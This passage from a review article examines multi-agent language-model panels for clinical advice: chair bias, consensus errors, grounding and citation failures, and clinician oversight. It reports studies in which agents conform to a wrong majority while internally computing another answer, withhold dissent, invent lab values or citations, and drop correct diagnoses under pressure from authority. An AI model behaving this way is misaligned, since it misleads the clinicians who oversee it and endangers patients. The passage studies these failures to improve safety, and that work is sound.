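The panel could reach consensus and still be wrong. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the best version missed 6 of the 30 patients who had a complication and raised 26 false alarms. Only two cases ended without consensus, so at least 30 of these 32 errors were made with it. Some errors would be unavoidable, because a patient with a true risk of 15% will sometimes have a stroke. The panel's AUROC, a measure of how well it separated patients with complications from those without, was 84.2, against 81.3 for a single surgeon agent with the same information, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A hospital would learn more from the spread of the first three estimates than from the rate of consensus.

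### How much the chair decides

Panels lose dissent when agents yield to the majority, the chair rules against the minority, or a summary hides the disagreement, as when the chair in the oesophagus case attributed the conflict between three incompatible staging rules to terminology. The audit described above counted how often chairs suppressed a correct minority or deferred to authority, but it could not show what the same panel would have decided under a different chair.

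Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran that experiment in *Consistent but Biased*. They simulated a spine surgery department with seven agents and gave it 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. A resident, a radiologist, a neurologist, an anaesthetist and a rehabilitation physician reported on each case once, and the software replayed their statements word for word in every run. A deputy then discussed the options with the rehabilitation physician, and the chair decided.

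Only the instructions to the chair and its deputy changed. The neutral chair could run the meeting in any way. The consultative chair had to invite opinions and respond to objections, the autocratic chair had to rule quickly and dismiss objections, and the avoidant chair had to magnify risks and seek more evidence. Each chair ruled on every case three times.

| Chair | Operate now | More tests first | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
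|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 42% | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 52% | 48% | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 7% | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

The chairs differed mainly over when to operate. The first three chairs kept surgery as the plan in every ruling, and the avoidant chair did so in 88% of its rulings. But timing matters when the spinal cord is compressed, and the chair's manner determined it for most of these patients.

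The autocratic and avoidant chairs look more reliable than the neutral one if reliability means giving the same answer three times. The fifth column shows why that is misleading. Suppose a chair ignored the patient and drew lots, with a 93.3% chance of "operate now" and a 6.7% chance of "more tests". Three draws would match in

0.933³ + 0.067³ ≈ 81%

of cases. The autocratic chair's rulings matched in 85%, barely more. The neutral chair's rulings matched in only half of the cases, but chance alone would have produced 25%. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, and it did not rise under either forceful chair. With only 20 cases the kappas are very uncertain, so the experiment can't exclude a small improvement.

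The autocratic chair's decisions varied between runs in only three cases, the same three in which the neutral chair never chose immediate surgery. Its choices were not really random. It seems to have ranked the patients in much the same order as the neutral chair but used a far lower threshold for operating. Running it a hundred times would not reveal that bias, because every run would share it.

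One case was a 75-year-old man whose walking had worsened for two years. His scans showed pressure on the spinal cord and signs consistent with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that can cause the same symptoms. The neutral chair reached a different conclusion in each of three runs: surgery, conservative care and more tests. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The man's real doctors also performed that operation. His walking kept getting worse for a year, and they then put in a shunt to drain the fluid. The autocratic chair's three identical rulings would have given a doctor no hint of the competing explanation, though the outcome doesn't prove that the operation was a mistake.

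Bai and colleagues tested whether the chairs' choices depended on explicit instructions about treatment. In the first version, the avoidant chair was told to prefer the non-operative option, and the autocratic chair was given a sample phrase for dismissing rehabilitation medicine. The second version described only personality and did not mention treatment or tests. The autocratic chair still chose immediate surgery in 77.5% of runs, compared with 15% for the avoidant chair. On ten of the cases, the researchers also ran the chair and deputy on a different model, and the rates were 80% and 0%. Because the deputy's instructions changed along with the chair's, the deputy may account for some of the effect.

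Under the consultative chair, the deputy raised 6.2 objections per run instead of 3.4, but the share of immediate operations did not detectably change. A long list of objections in a panel's record is therefore weak evidence that they influenced the decision. In 60 runs, the neutral chair never put the choice to the family or waited to consult them. Guidelines accept either surgery or supervised rehabilitation for mild forms of this disease, so for some patients the decision should rest partly on what they want. No agent in the experiment represented patients' preferences, and the chair's temperament influenced the decision in their place.

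### What remains inside an agent that yields

When an agent changes its answer to match the others, it may have found their argument convincing or may simply have repeated their answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for the difference in the models' internal activity. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody mentions. The agent first answered correctly on its own. Three scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, and the agent answered again.

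The four models differed in how often they gave in to the majority, from 8% of questions for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou examined the agents that gave in, using a tool that estimates which words a model is close to producing. They measured how often the agent's unstated premise was among the top 100 words and subtracted the rate for an unrelated word. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 and 24 for the other two models, and 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In three of the four models, then, some agents that stated the majority's answer were still computing a premise of their own.

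Ni and Zou do not call this belief, because a model may process "Spain" simply because the question calls for it, whatever it goes on to answer. In the two Qwen models, strengthening the internal signal for the original step brought back the original answer in up to 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated signal. It had no such effect in the other two models. Counting the hidden answers as votes was no better than counting the stated ones, except in the later rounds of one model's debates. The finding is a reason to distrust models that change their answers during debate, but it does not yet provide a way to recover their views.

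Whether agents could see their own earlier answers affected how often they gave in. When the researchers hid the earlier answer, the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in rose from 8% to 89%. Two other models also gave in more often, while Llama's rate fell from 90% to 71%. The experiment used factual questions and scripted opponents, so these figures won't carry over to a consultation. But MedAgents withholds the specialists' own notes from them when they vote, and a developer could easily test the panel with those notes shown and hidden.

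### Debate against a plain vote

If agents often yield without being persuaded, discussion may add little to the votes they would have cast without it. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate among five copies of a model with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. Averaged over seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 76.9% with a vote and at most 73.8% with debate. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 62.0%, 72.4% and at most 69.9%. Arithmetic questions account for much of the gap between debate and voting.

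On professional medicine questions, the results were closer. Debate scored one or two points higher than the vote with Qwen and lower with Llama. The result most favourable to consultation panels came when the researchers gave the Qwen agents different roles, including a doctor and a psychologist. The best debate then scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of about five questions.

Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a mathematical model. Each agent keeps a tally of support for every answer and chooses in proportion to it. After each round, it adds one point for every answer it has heard. Let *p* be the share of an agent's tally that supports the right answer. If its peers are on average as likely to be right as it is, then

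expected *p* after a round = *p* before the round

Debate moves some answers towards the truth and others away from it, and these changes cancel out on average, a process mathematicians call a martingale. The improvement comes from voting, because when individual answers are slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority answer is right more often.

The theorem makes the questionable assumption that agents only count answers. Under this assumption, an agent that quotes the allergy letter adds one point for fosfomycin, the same as an agent that guesses. A doctor who read the letter would consider the question settled. The theorem thus leaves out the main reason for holding a consultation: someone may know something the others have missed.

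In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether agents use each other's reasons. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered hard mathematics and science questions in three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent received its peers' answers and shortened reasoning before revising its own answer. In the self-correction condition, each agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. Both conditions ended in a vote.

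Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six combinations of model and question set, although the difference was not significant for Llama. On the science and logic questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% with self-correction and 60.7% with debate, but agreement within the team was higher after debate (90.1% against 81.7%). Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. When the agents were instead given reasoning about unrelated problems, Qwen did better than with debate on both sets of questions, which suggests that the relevant arguments helped little.

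The individual changes of mind fit the martingale model surprisingly well. On the science and logic questions, Qwen agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Because about 60 in every 100 answers were right, they lost about as many right answers as they gained, roughly eight per 100. The study used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without specialist roles, so it is weak evidence about a panel of the strongest current models. It does offer a fair test for such a panel, which is to give every agent a second look at its own answer and see whether the other agents' comments add anything.

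### When discussion can beat a vote

The best case for discussion comes from tasks in which each agent holds a different piece of the evidence. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a team whose majority starts out wrong. Three quantities matter: the rate *c* at which agents who disagree state the majority's answer anyway, the rate *a* at which those agents also adopt it in private, and the net rate *γ* at which agents who meet open dissent correct themselves. The team can recover only if *c* stays below

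*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

With *γ* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, a correct minority shrinks with each round if agents hide their disagreement more than about 55% of the time, and grows if they hide it less often.

The researchers estimated these rates by asking each agent for its answer twice, once for the team and once with a promise that nobody would see it. Across nine models, discussion helped less the further a team was above its limit. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. When the researchers forced agents to state their private answers, only one of four models improved, because the other three had rarely withheld their answers.

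Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, withheld less, but they more readily adopted the majority's answer in private and tended to share only evidence that supported their own choice. Switching the reasoning off increased the gain from discussion, so a stronger model is not automatically a better panel member.

Of the four sets of tasks, agents withheld dissent most on the medical set, where even the crucial clue was weak compared with the case description everyone shared. They withheld it least where each private clue ruled out an option. If this pattern holds, an agent that has found the allergy letter would probably speak up, because the letter rules out cefalexin, but one that has noticed a slightly odd potassium result might not. Most medical panels also give every agent the same case, so the agents have less to learn from each other in discussion.

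### Ways to protect dissent

Developers can assign one agent to oppose the emerging answer. Bai and colleagues cite work on a "Catfish Agent" for clinical panels, which found that agents converge too early unless one of them has this role. However, the dissenter could talk the panel out of a right answer. Wang and colleagues warn that after a simple instruction to challenge, models "abandon any answer once an authority questions it." Their system, ProbeGuard, therefore tells the model to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.

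Even a careful challenge can do more harm than good. If a panel is right in 90 of 100 cases, challenges at ProbeGuard's rates (roughly 20% of wrong answers overturned and 5% of right ones) would overturn two wrong answers and four or five right ones. The two kinds of reversal would balance only if a fifth of the panel's answers were wrong, and even then some of the overturned wrong answers would be replaced by other wrong ones. A dissenter is more useful for warning the clinician than for overruling the panel.

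The wording can also put the burden of proof on the dissenter. The devil's advocate in *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) must challenge every proposed diagnosis, but it may vote to remove one only if it has a specific counterargument from the clinical note. This rule works best for disputes about facts, because the note may contain nothing to cite when the dispute is about what the patient would want.

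**A rule for overturning the majority.** He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, held debates between three companies' models on 1,754 questions in science, mathematics and common sense. The models ended up split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone dissenter was right on 175, or about a quarter. The researchers compared several ways of deciding when to side with the dissenter:

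| Rule | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 |
| Ask GPT-4o to read the debate and rule | 70 | 94 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 |

Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier, not a language model. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter held firm, who introduced new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. It helped mainly because it was cautious, but it left 136 of the 175 correct dissenters overruled and raised overall accuracy by only 1.7 points. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same answers on which they report the results, which makes the gain look larger. With one threshold for all sets, the gain was 1.1 points.

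A hospital would need many of its own cases with known outcomes to train such a rule. It would also have to weigh the errors differently, because the study treats a wrong reversal as cancelling a right one, whereas in medicine one error may be a missed infection and another an unnecessary blood test. GPT-4o's poor result is more useful for now, because it gives developers reason not to assume that a language model added as referee will recognise when the minority is right.

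Saving the votes cast before discussion preserves dissent even if panel members later change their votes. Nguyen and colleagues found these first votes more informative than the final ones. The record should also include the reasons for each vote, because a clinician can't tell from a two-to-one split alone whether to open a letter, call a specialist or talk to the patient.

A developer can save the specialists' statements, as Bai and colleagues did, and have the chair rule on them again. Repeated runs with the same chair show how much its rulings vary. In half of the spine cases, three runs under the ordinary chair did not all produce the same ruling. A moderately different chair can also reveal a bias that every run under the first one shares. Extreme chairs are a poor choice for this test, because switching from the autocratic to the avoidant one would change the ruling in nearly every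 case and so would not single out any particular cases.

**Conflicts passed to a clinician.** Nguyen and colleagues' counts for Qwen3-32B suggest that a clinician who reviewed every split among the first votes would look at about one exam question in five and find an error in about two-fifths of those. That seems worth the effort, though the clinician would still miss answers that were wrong and unanimous from the start. Software could reduce the work by first checking disputed facts against the record and passing on only the disputes that remain. A dispute about what the patient would accept should go to the clinician even if all three agents end up agreeing, because their agreement is not evidence of what the patient wants.

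## Whether a panel's claims rest on the patient record and the literature

Software can settle a disputed fact by looking it up in the patient's record, but nobody disputes a false statement that every agent repeats. Grounding is the link between a claim and the patient record, image or publication that supports it. It can fail in four ways, shown here with the woman who has a bladder infection:

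- **A finding that is not in the record.** An agent reports a blood test that she never had. A search of the record for that test exposes the mistake.
- **A finding in the record that nobody used.** The allergy letter is in her file, but no agent mentions it, so checking every sentence of the recommendation would not reveal it.
- **A reference that does not exist.** An agent cites a trial of fosfomycin in kidney failure that nobody ever published. Looking up the title is enough to find this out.
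- **A real reference that does not support the claim.** The trial exists, but it enrolled only women with healthy kidneys. Somebody has to read the paper to notice.

The audit of panel designs flagged unsupported findings more often than ignored input. But omissions caused most of the severe errors in NOHARM, so ignored input may well do more harm than unsupported findings.

### How an invented laboratory value becomes a fact

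The woman takes warfarin, so her doctors monitor her INR, a measure of how slowly her blood clots. They usually aim for a value between 2 and 3, and a much higher one means a risk of bleeding. Suppose her latest result is 2.4, but the cardiology agent writes 4.8. The number is believable, because infections and antibiotics often raise the INR of people on warfarin. In a panel built like MedAgents but able to write out its advice in full, the number could travel like this:

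| Step | Wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology agent's analysis | "INR 4.8, above target" | Nothing in the record |
| Pharmacology agent's analysis | "With an INR of 4.8, ciprofloxacin is dangerous" | The cardiology agent's sentence |
| Chair's report | "Laboratory results: INR 4.8" | The two analyses |
| Specialists' votes | Five approvals, and a comment that she could bleed if she falls | The chair's report |
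| Recommendation | "Withhold warfarin. All specialists agree." | The approved report |

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and who repeated it. The first row still shows that the number is one agent's statement. The chair then drops the agent's name and files the number under laboratory results, so it looks like a machine measurement from then on. The pharmacology agent and the final agent both have the patient's record and could look the value up, but neither is instructed to.

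The approvals all rest on one agent's number and add no evidence, but a clinician would see five specialists in agreement. Following their advice would leave the patient without protection against clots because of a test result that doesn't exist. A provenance record would show that the number came from one agent, had no source and was then repeated several times.

### How readily models accept a false detail

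The example assumes that agents build on a false detail instead of questioning it. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 medical queries that each contained one fabrication. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives the example of "serum neurostatin", a laboratory test that does not exist. A model failed if it elaborated on the fabricated detail, and failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across six models and several prompting methods. A short warning in the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%.

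A model that elaborates on a false detail doesn't always change its final answer. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do by adding one false sentence in support of a wrong option to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models abandoned 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right. When the false sentence was presented as a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure, they abandoned 69.5%.

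These figures are probably somewhat too high. Clinical reviewers checked a sample and judged that the original answer still held after the addition in only 84.3% of items, so switching may have been justified in some of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched away from 65.0% of its correct answers, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.4, although Gemini was slightly more accurate on the original questions.

In a second version, the models received a true sentence supporting the right option and a false one supporting each of the others. They then abandoned only 18.7% of their right answers, and average accuracy was almost unchanged at 70.5%. This supports having a second agent on a panel report the INR directly from the record, so that 2.4 appears next to 4.8. The comparison isn't exact, because conflicting sentences about every option may alert a model that some are false.

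The way a false statement is written also affects whether AI models accept it. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes tests of 20 models, in which mistakes in realistic discharge notes fooled the models more often than mistakes in social media posts did. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers had inserted one false recommendation into each real note. An agent's analysis reads much like a discharge note, with confident clinical prose under a specialist's title, so other agents are likely to accept it. However, the tests covered single models, not agents reading each other's work.

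### A stroke panel with fewer invented and missing findings

In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a multiagent system's invented and missing findings, using published case reports and the records of real stroke patients from two hospitals. The system has to choose between a clot-dissolving drug, mechanical clot removal, standard medical treatment, and the conclusion that the patient has not had this kind of stroke.

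The agents work in sequence and do not debate. One summarises the record, another reasons through four steps that clinicians derived from guidelines, and a third restricts the answer to the four options. Yan and colleagues compared how six models performed alone and inside this framework.

| | Models alone, average | Panel, average | Panel on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a hallucination | 33.6% | 20.6% | 10.9% |
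| Outputs with an omission | 38.5% | 24.5% | 14.7% |
| Clinical safety rating, out of 5 | 3.70 | 4.01 | 4.36 |

For each case, the raters marked yes or no for whether the output contained any hallucination and whether it contained any omission. An output with five invented findings therefore counts the same as an output with one, and a wrong age counts the same as an invented brain scan. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object to such counts in orthodontics because acting on an invented protocol carries a different risk from reading an invented citation.

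The improvement is substantial, but about one in five panel outputs still contained something invented, and about one in four left something out. Depending on how often both errors occurred in the same output, between 24.5% and 45.1% of outputs had at least one of these errors. For the best version, the range is 14.7% to 25.6%.

The counts alone can't justify Yan and colleagues' suggestion that the best version's rates may be acceptable for decision support. Clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding in patients who should not receive them, so a hospital would need to know how many of the omissions involved a reason to withhold the drug. The researchers also excluded patients with incomplete records, which leave a model the most gaps to fill.

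It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from dividing the work. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the summaries for all six models tested, so the other five worked from summaries by the model with the best safety results. The summary also added only 0.6 percentage points to the accuracy of treatment choices, compared with 6.3 points for the guideline steps and 3.8 for the fixed options. It added more, 4.1 points, for classifying the cause of the stroke. A hospital interested mainly in treatment should test a version that gives the reasoning agent the full record, because any summary can omit a finding.

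Physicians chose the right treatment 88.6% of the time with the output and 73.1% without it, and junior doctors and non-specialists gained most. These averages don't show whether physicians noticed the invented findings.

### Whether citations support the claims

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) refers to research in which more citations made answers seem more credible to readers, whether or not the sources supported them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the patient and the decision.

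A language model without a search tool has to cite from memory. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, gave models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse. When told to give a PubMed ID for every claim, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different IDs. Of these, 5.9% did not exist, 78.9% belonged to real papers in unrelated fields, and only 15.3% led to papers about neuromuscular disease. A program that checked only whether each ID existed would have passed about 94% of them.

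A correct answer can also have a faulty citation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement*, a Llama 3 system that searched approved documents followed heart-health guidelines in every answer, but some of its links led to web pages that did not exist.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into statements and compares each one with its cited source. They tested seven models on 800 common medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Web search helped, but about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with search still had no support in their cited sources.

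In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models under easier conditions. They wrote 222 questions from four heart and diabetes guidelines, gave each model the relevant sections, and told it to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best models' quotations fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims.

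Most of the claims that lacked full support were partly supported. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation covered only the drug and dose, not the timing. A clinician could easily take the quotation as proof of the whole sentence. When the researchers searched the supplied sections again, they found full support for many more claims, which raised Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. The model had often been given the evidence but had not quoted it. This is a milder fault than inventing a claim, but it leaves the clinician to find the missing evidence.

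Measured rates of support depend on how strict the checker is. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, compared an automated checker with human coders on 100 medical statements. They disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the humans found support where the checker did not. Automated checks of this kind may therefore somewhat overstate how often statements lack support. The study could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements against a cited page.

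A lenient definition of support raises the reported rate. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that takes its evidence from a structured database of publications, and they report 99% "claim-support agreement" in an audit of 200 claims, counting every claim that the cited abstract did not contradict. The abstract directly supported only 53% of the claims, and most of the other abstracts were on the right topic but did not make the claim.

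Training can reduce unsupported claims. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians reviewed 300 cited claims, half from a model trained only to reach correct answers and half from one also trained to cite faithfully. They found no support for 29.9% of the first model's claims and 5.2% of the second's. The sample deliberately included extra suspected fabrications, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

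### Retracted and outdated papers

A cited paper can exist and support the claim even though its journal has retracted it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The questions ranged from a request for an overview of the topic to whether and why the journal had retracted the article. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools sold for research did so for none. Depending on the tool, 13% to 53% of the topic overviews included retracted papers without a warning.

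*AI misuse of retracted literature* posed 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT relied on retracted work in 74 of its answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. Because the questions came from the retracted papers, a tool that is good at finding the most relevant paper would do badly. DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers or simply not found them.

The tools in both studies date from 2025. A developer can fix much of this by checking every citation against a list of retractions. Outdated guidelines are harder to catch, because journals rarely retract them. Zhang and colleagues note that an accurate quotation from an old source can support a claim that is no longer right. A panel therefore has to show the date of each guideline as well as the quotation.

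### What retrieval can add

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input before the model answers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual method. The software divides the documents into short chunks, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the chunks closest in meaning to the question. A hospital can update the collection without retraining the model. Even with retrieval, the model can add statements that the passages do not support.

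Source passages need labels so that readers can trace claims to them. Ahmed and colleagues gave one version of their system the text of overlapping sources without PubMed numbers, and it produced no verifiable citations. They conclude that traceability requires a structured database, but the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that labelling every passage may be enough. Their models received ordinary guideline sections, each with an identifier, and most attached exact quotations from a named section to more than 90% of their claims.

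Retrieval from a patient's record has a different weakness, because it returns only what the agent searches for. A search for kidney function and current drugs would bring up the woman's blood tests and warfarin, but might miss an old letter about an antibiotic. Retrieval can also bring in mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues put 15 false statements into their system's evidence, and the model resisted 12. It repeated two in full, both about treatment, including a claim that corticosteroids harm boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for whom they are standard care.

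### Why a checker needs the original record

A developer can add an agent that checks the others' work. If this checker reads only the discussion, it can find contradictions and weak arguments, but it can't find an error that an agent made when first reading the case. For example, panels for two patients could produce identical discussions when one patient has an INR of 4.8 and the other has an INR of 2.4 that an agent misreported as 4.8. The checker would receive the same input for both, so even a more capable model would have no basis for approving one and rejecting the other.

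The same problem arises with references. Ahmed and colleagues asked three language models to rate how verifiable answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers without usable references scored 4.3 to 4.6, about the same as answers with real ones. When the models also received a report showing which references were in PubMed, the scores for answers without usable references fell to about 1.4, while those for answers with real references stayed at about 4.6.

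*MedFabric* (2026) argues that tests overstate how well software detects small medical fabrications when they supply the correct source passage. Checking is harder when the software must first find the right evidence, so a hospital should test it on complete records rather than preselected paragraphs.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a simple filter that rejects any text containing a number it can't trace to the input data. The filter would stop the INR of 4.8, but it would not stop an agent from presenting an old INR of 2.4 as today's result. According to the paper, the filter limits fabrication but not misinterpretation. The paper also cites a system in which mandatory web checks cut hallucinations from about 10% to 3% but made responses three to five times slower.

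A checker can detect an invented INR by searching the record for the value the panel cited. To detect an omission, such as the unused allergy letter, it has to start with the record, list the findings that could change treatment, and see whether the panel dealt with each one. A checker that uses the same model as the panel may overlook the same findings, so it helps to add a fixed rule that always extracts allergies.

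### Answers that change without new evidence

A grounded answer should change when the evidence changes, and only then. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, present MED-STRESS, which tests whether models keep a correct diagnosis or other medical answer when a user pushes back. They gave nine models 800 questions and then challenged each correct answer over three turns, without offering any new clinical evidence. GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the kind of challenge:

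| Pressure from the user | Correct answers abandoned by the third turn |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests to check the answer | 16.2% |
| Warnings that a different answer is safer | 58.1% |
| A plausible but false physiological argument | 63.1% |
| Objections from a "Chief of Medicine" | 96.2% |

Overall, GPT-4o kept 41.5% of its correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept between 86% and 92%, so the weakness isn't inevitable. All nine models are older than today's best. In these tests a user put pressure on a single model, whereas in the experiments on yielding described earlier the pressure came from other agents. A panel could face both, first in its discussion and then when a senior doctor questions the recommendation.

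Xiao and colleagues also trained models to resist pressure to change their answers. After training, one small model kept 99.8% of its correct answers, up from 1.6%. But in a separate test that presented valid corrective evidence, models trained this way corrected only 59.7% of their initially wrong answers. Models trained with a rival method corrected 98.0%, but were much easier to persuade to abandon correct answers.

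Either kind of failure could occur with the invented INR. If a consultant says only that she doubts the value, a compliant panel may withdraw it, but it might also have withdrawn a real one. If she supplies the laboratory's result of 2.4, a panel trained to be firm may still keep reporting 4.8. She would learn more by asking when the test was done and where it appears in the record, and then looking there herself.

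## Oversight by clinicians and its limits

The consultant who looks up the INR for herself is the last safeguard in most clinical software. In a 2026 version of the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it (who answers for errors in law is discussed below). For the woman with the bladder infection, the argument that a clinician in charge makes a panel safe has four premises:

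1. Her doctor has time to check the panel's recommendation of cefalexin.
2. The doctor can see what needs checking, in this case the old allergy letter.
3. The doctor recognises that the recommendation is wrong.
4. The doctor prescribes something else, although every specialist on the panel approved cefalexin.

All four conditions must hold for the doctor to stop an error. If each held for 90% of a panel's errors, independently of the others, the doctor would let about a third of the errors through (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%).

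### Time to check, and something to check

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics where the median consultation lasted 11 minutes. If a doctor with 25 such patients a day spent five minutes comparing each recommendation with the record, the checking would take more than two hours.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under heavy mental load. A panel can add to that load. MedAgents produces seven analyses, a report and up to five rounds of votes, and a doctor with a full waiting room will probably read only the final recommendation.

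Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move towards having clinicians audit AI systems instead of reviewing each output, because case-by-case review can't keep up with the volume. In a hospital that did this, clinicians would no longer check the AI's output for most patients.

The second premise fails most often when the panel leaves something out. In the newer NOHARM tests, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. A coherent argument for cefalexin gives the doctor no reason to look for a letter. The checks discussed below would lead the doctor to it.

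### Recognising wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support. The most direct way to measure it is to plant errors in the advice and see how doctors respond.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted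 the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had error-free advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors reduced performance by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. Since no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

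Experienced clinicians are less easily misled by wrong AI suggestions, but their accuracy still suffers. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. A panel that gives sound advice for its first few weeks could build the same kind of trust.

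Clinicians' confidence is also a poor sign of whether the software is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not vary with the software's accuracy.

Errors planted by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied the second kind using CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then read CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could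 revise their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Their behaviour when they and CORA disagreed depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
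| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

These physicians were usually sensible to trust a supported answer, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. Their trust was misplaced when a wrong answer came with a plausible source. The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions, and physicians who already believed an answer may have judged its sources more favorably, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. Still, quotations that support only part of a claim, which were common in the tests described earlier, could easily have the same effect.

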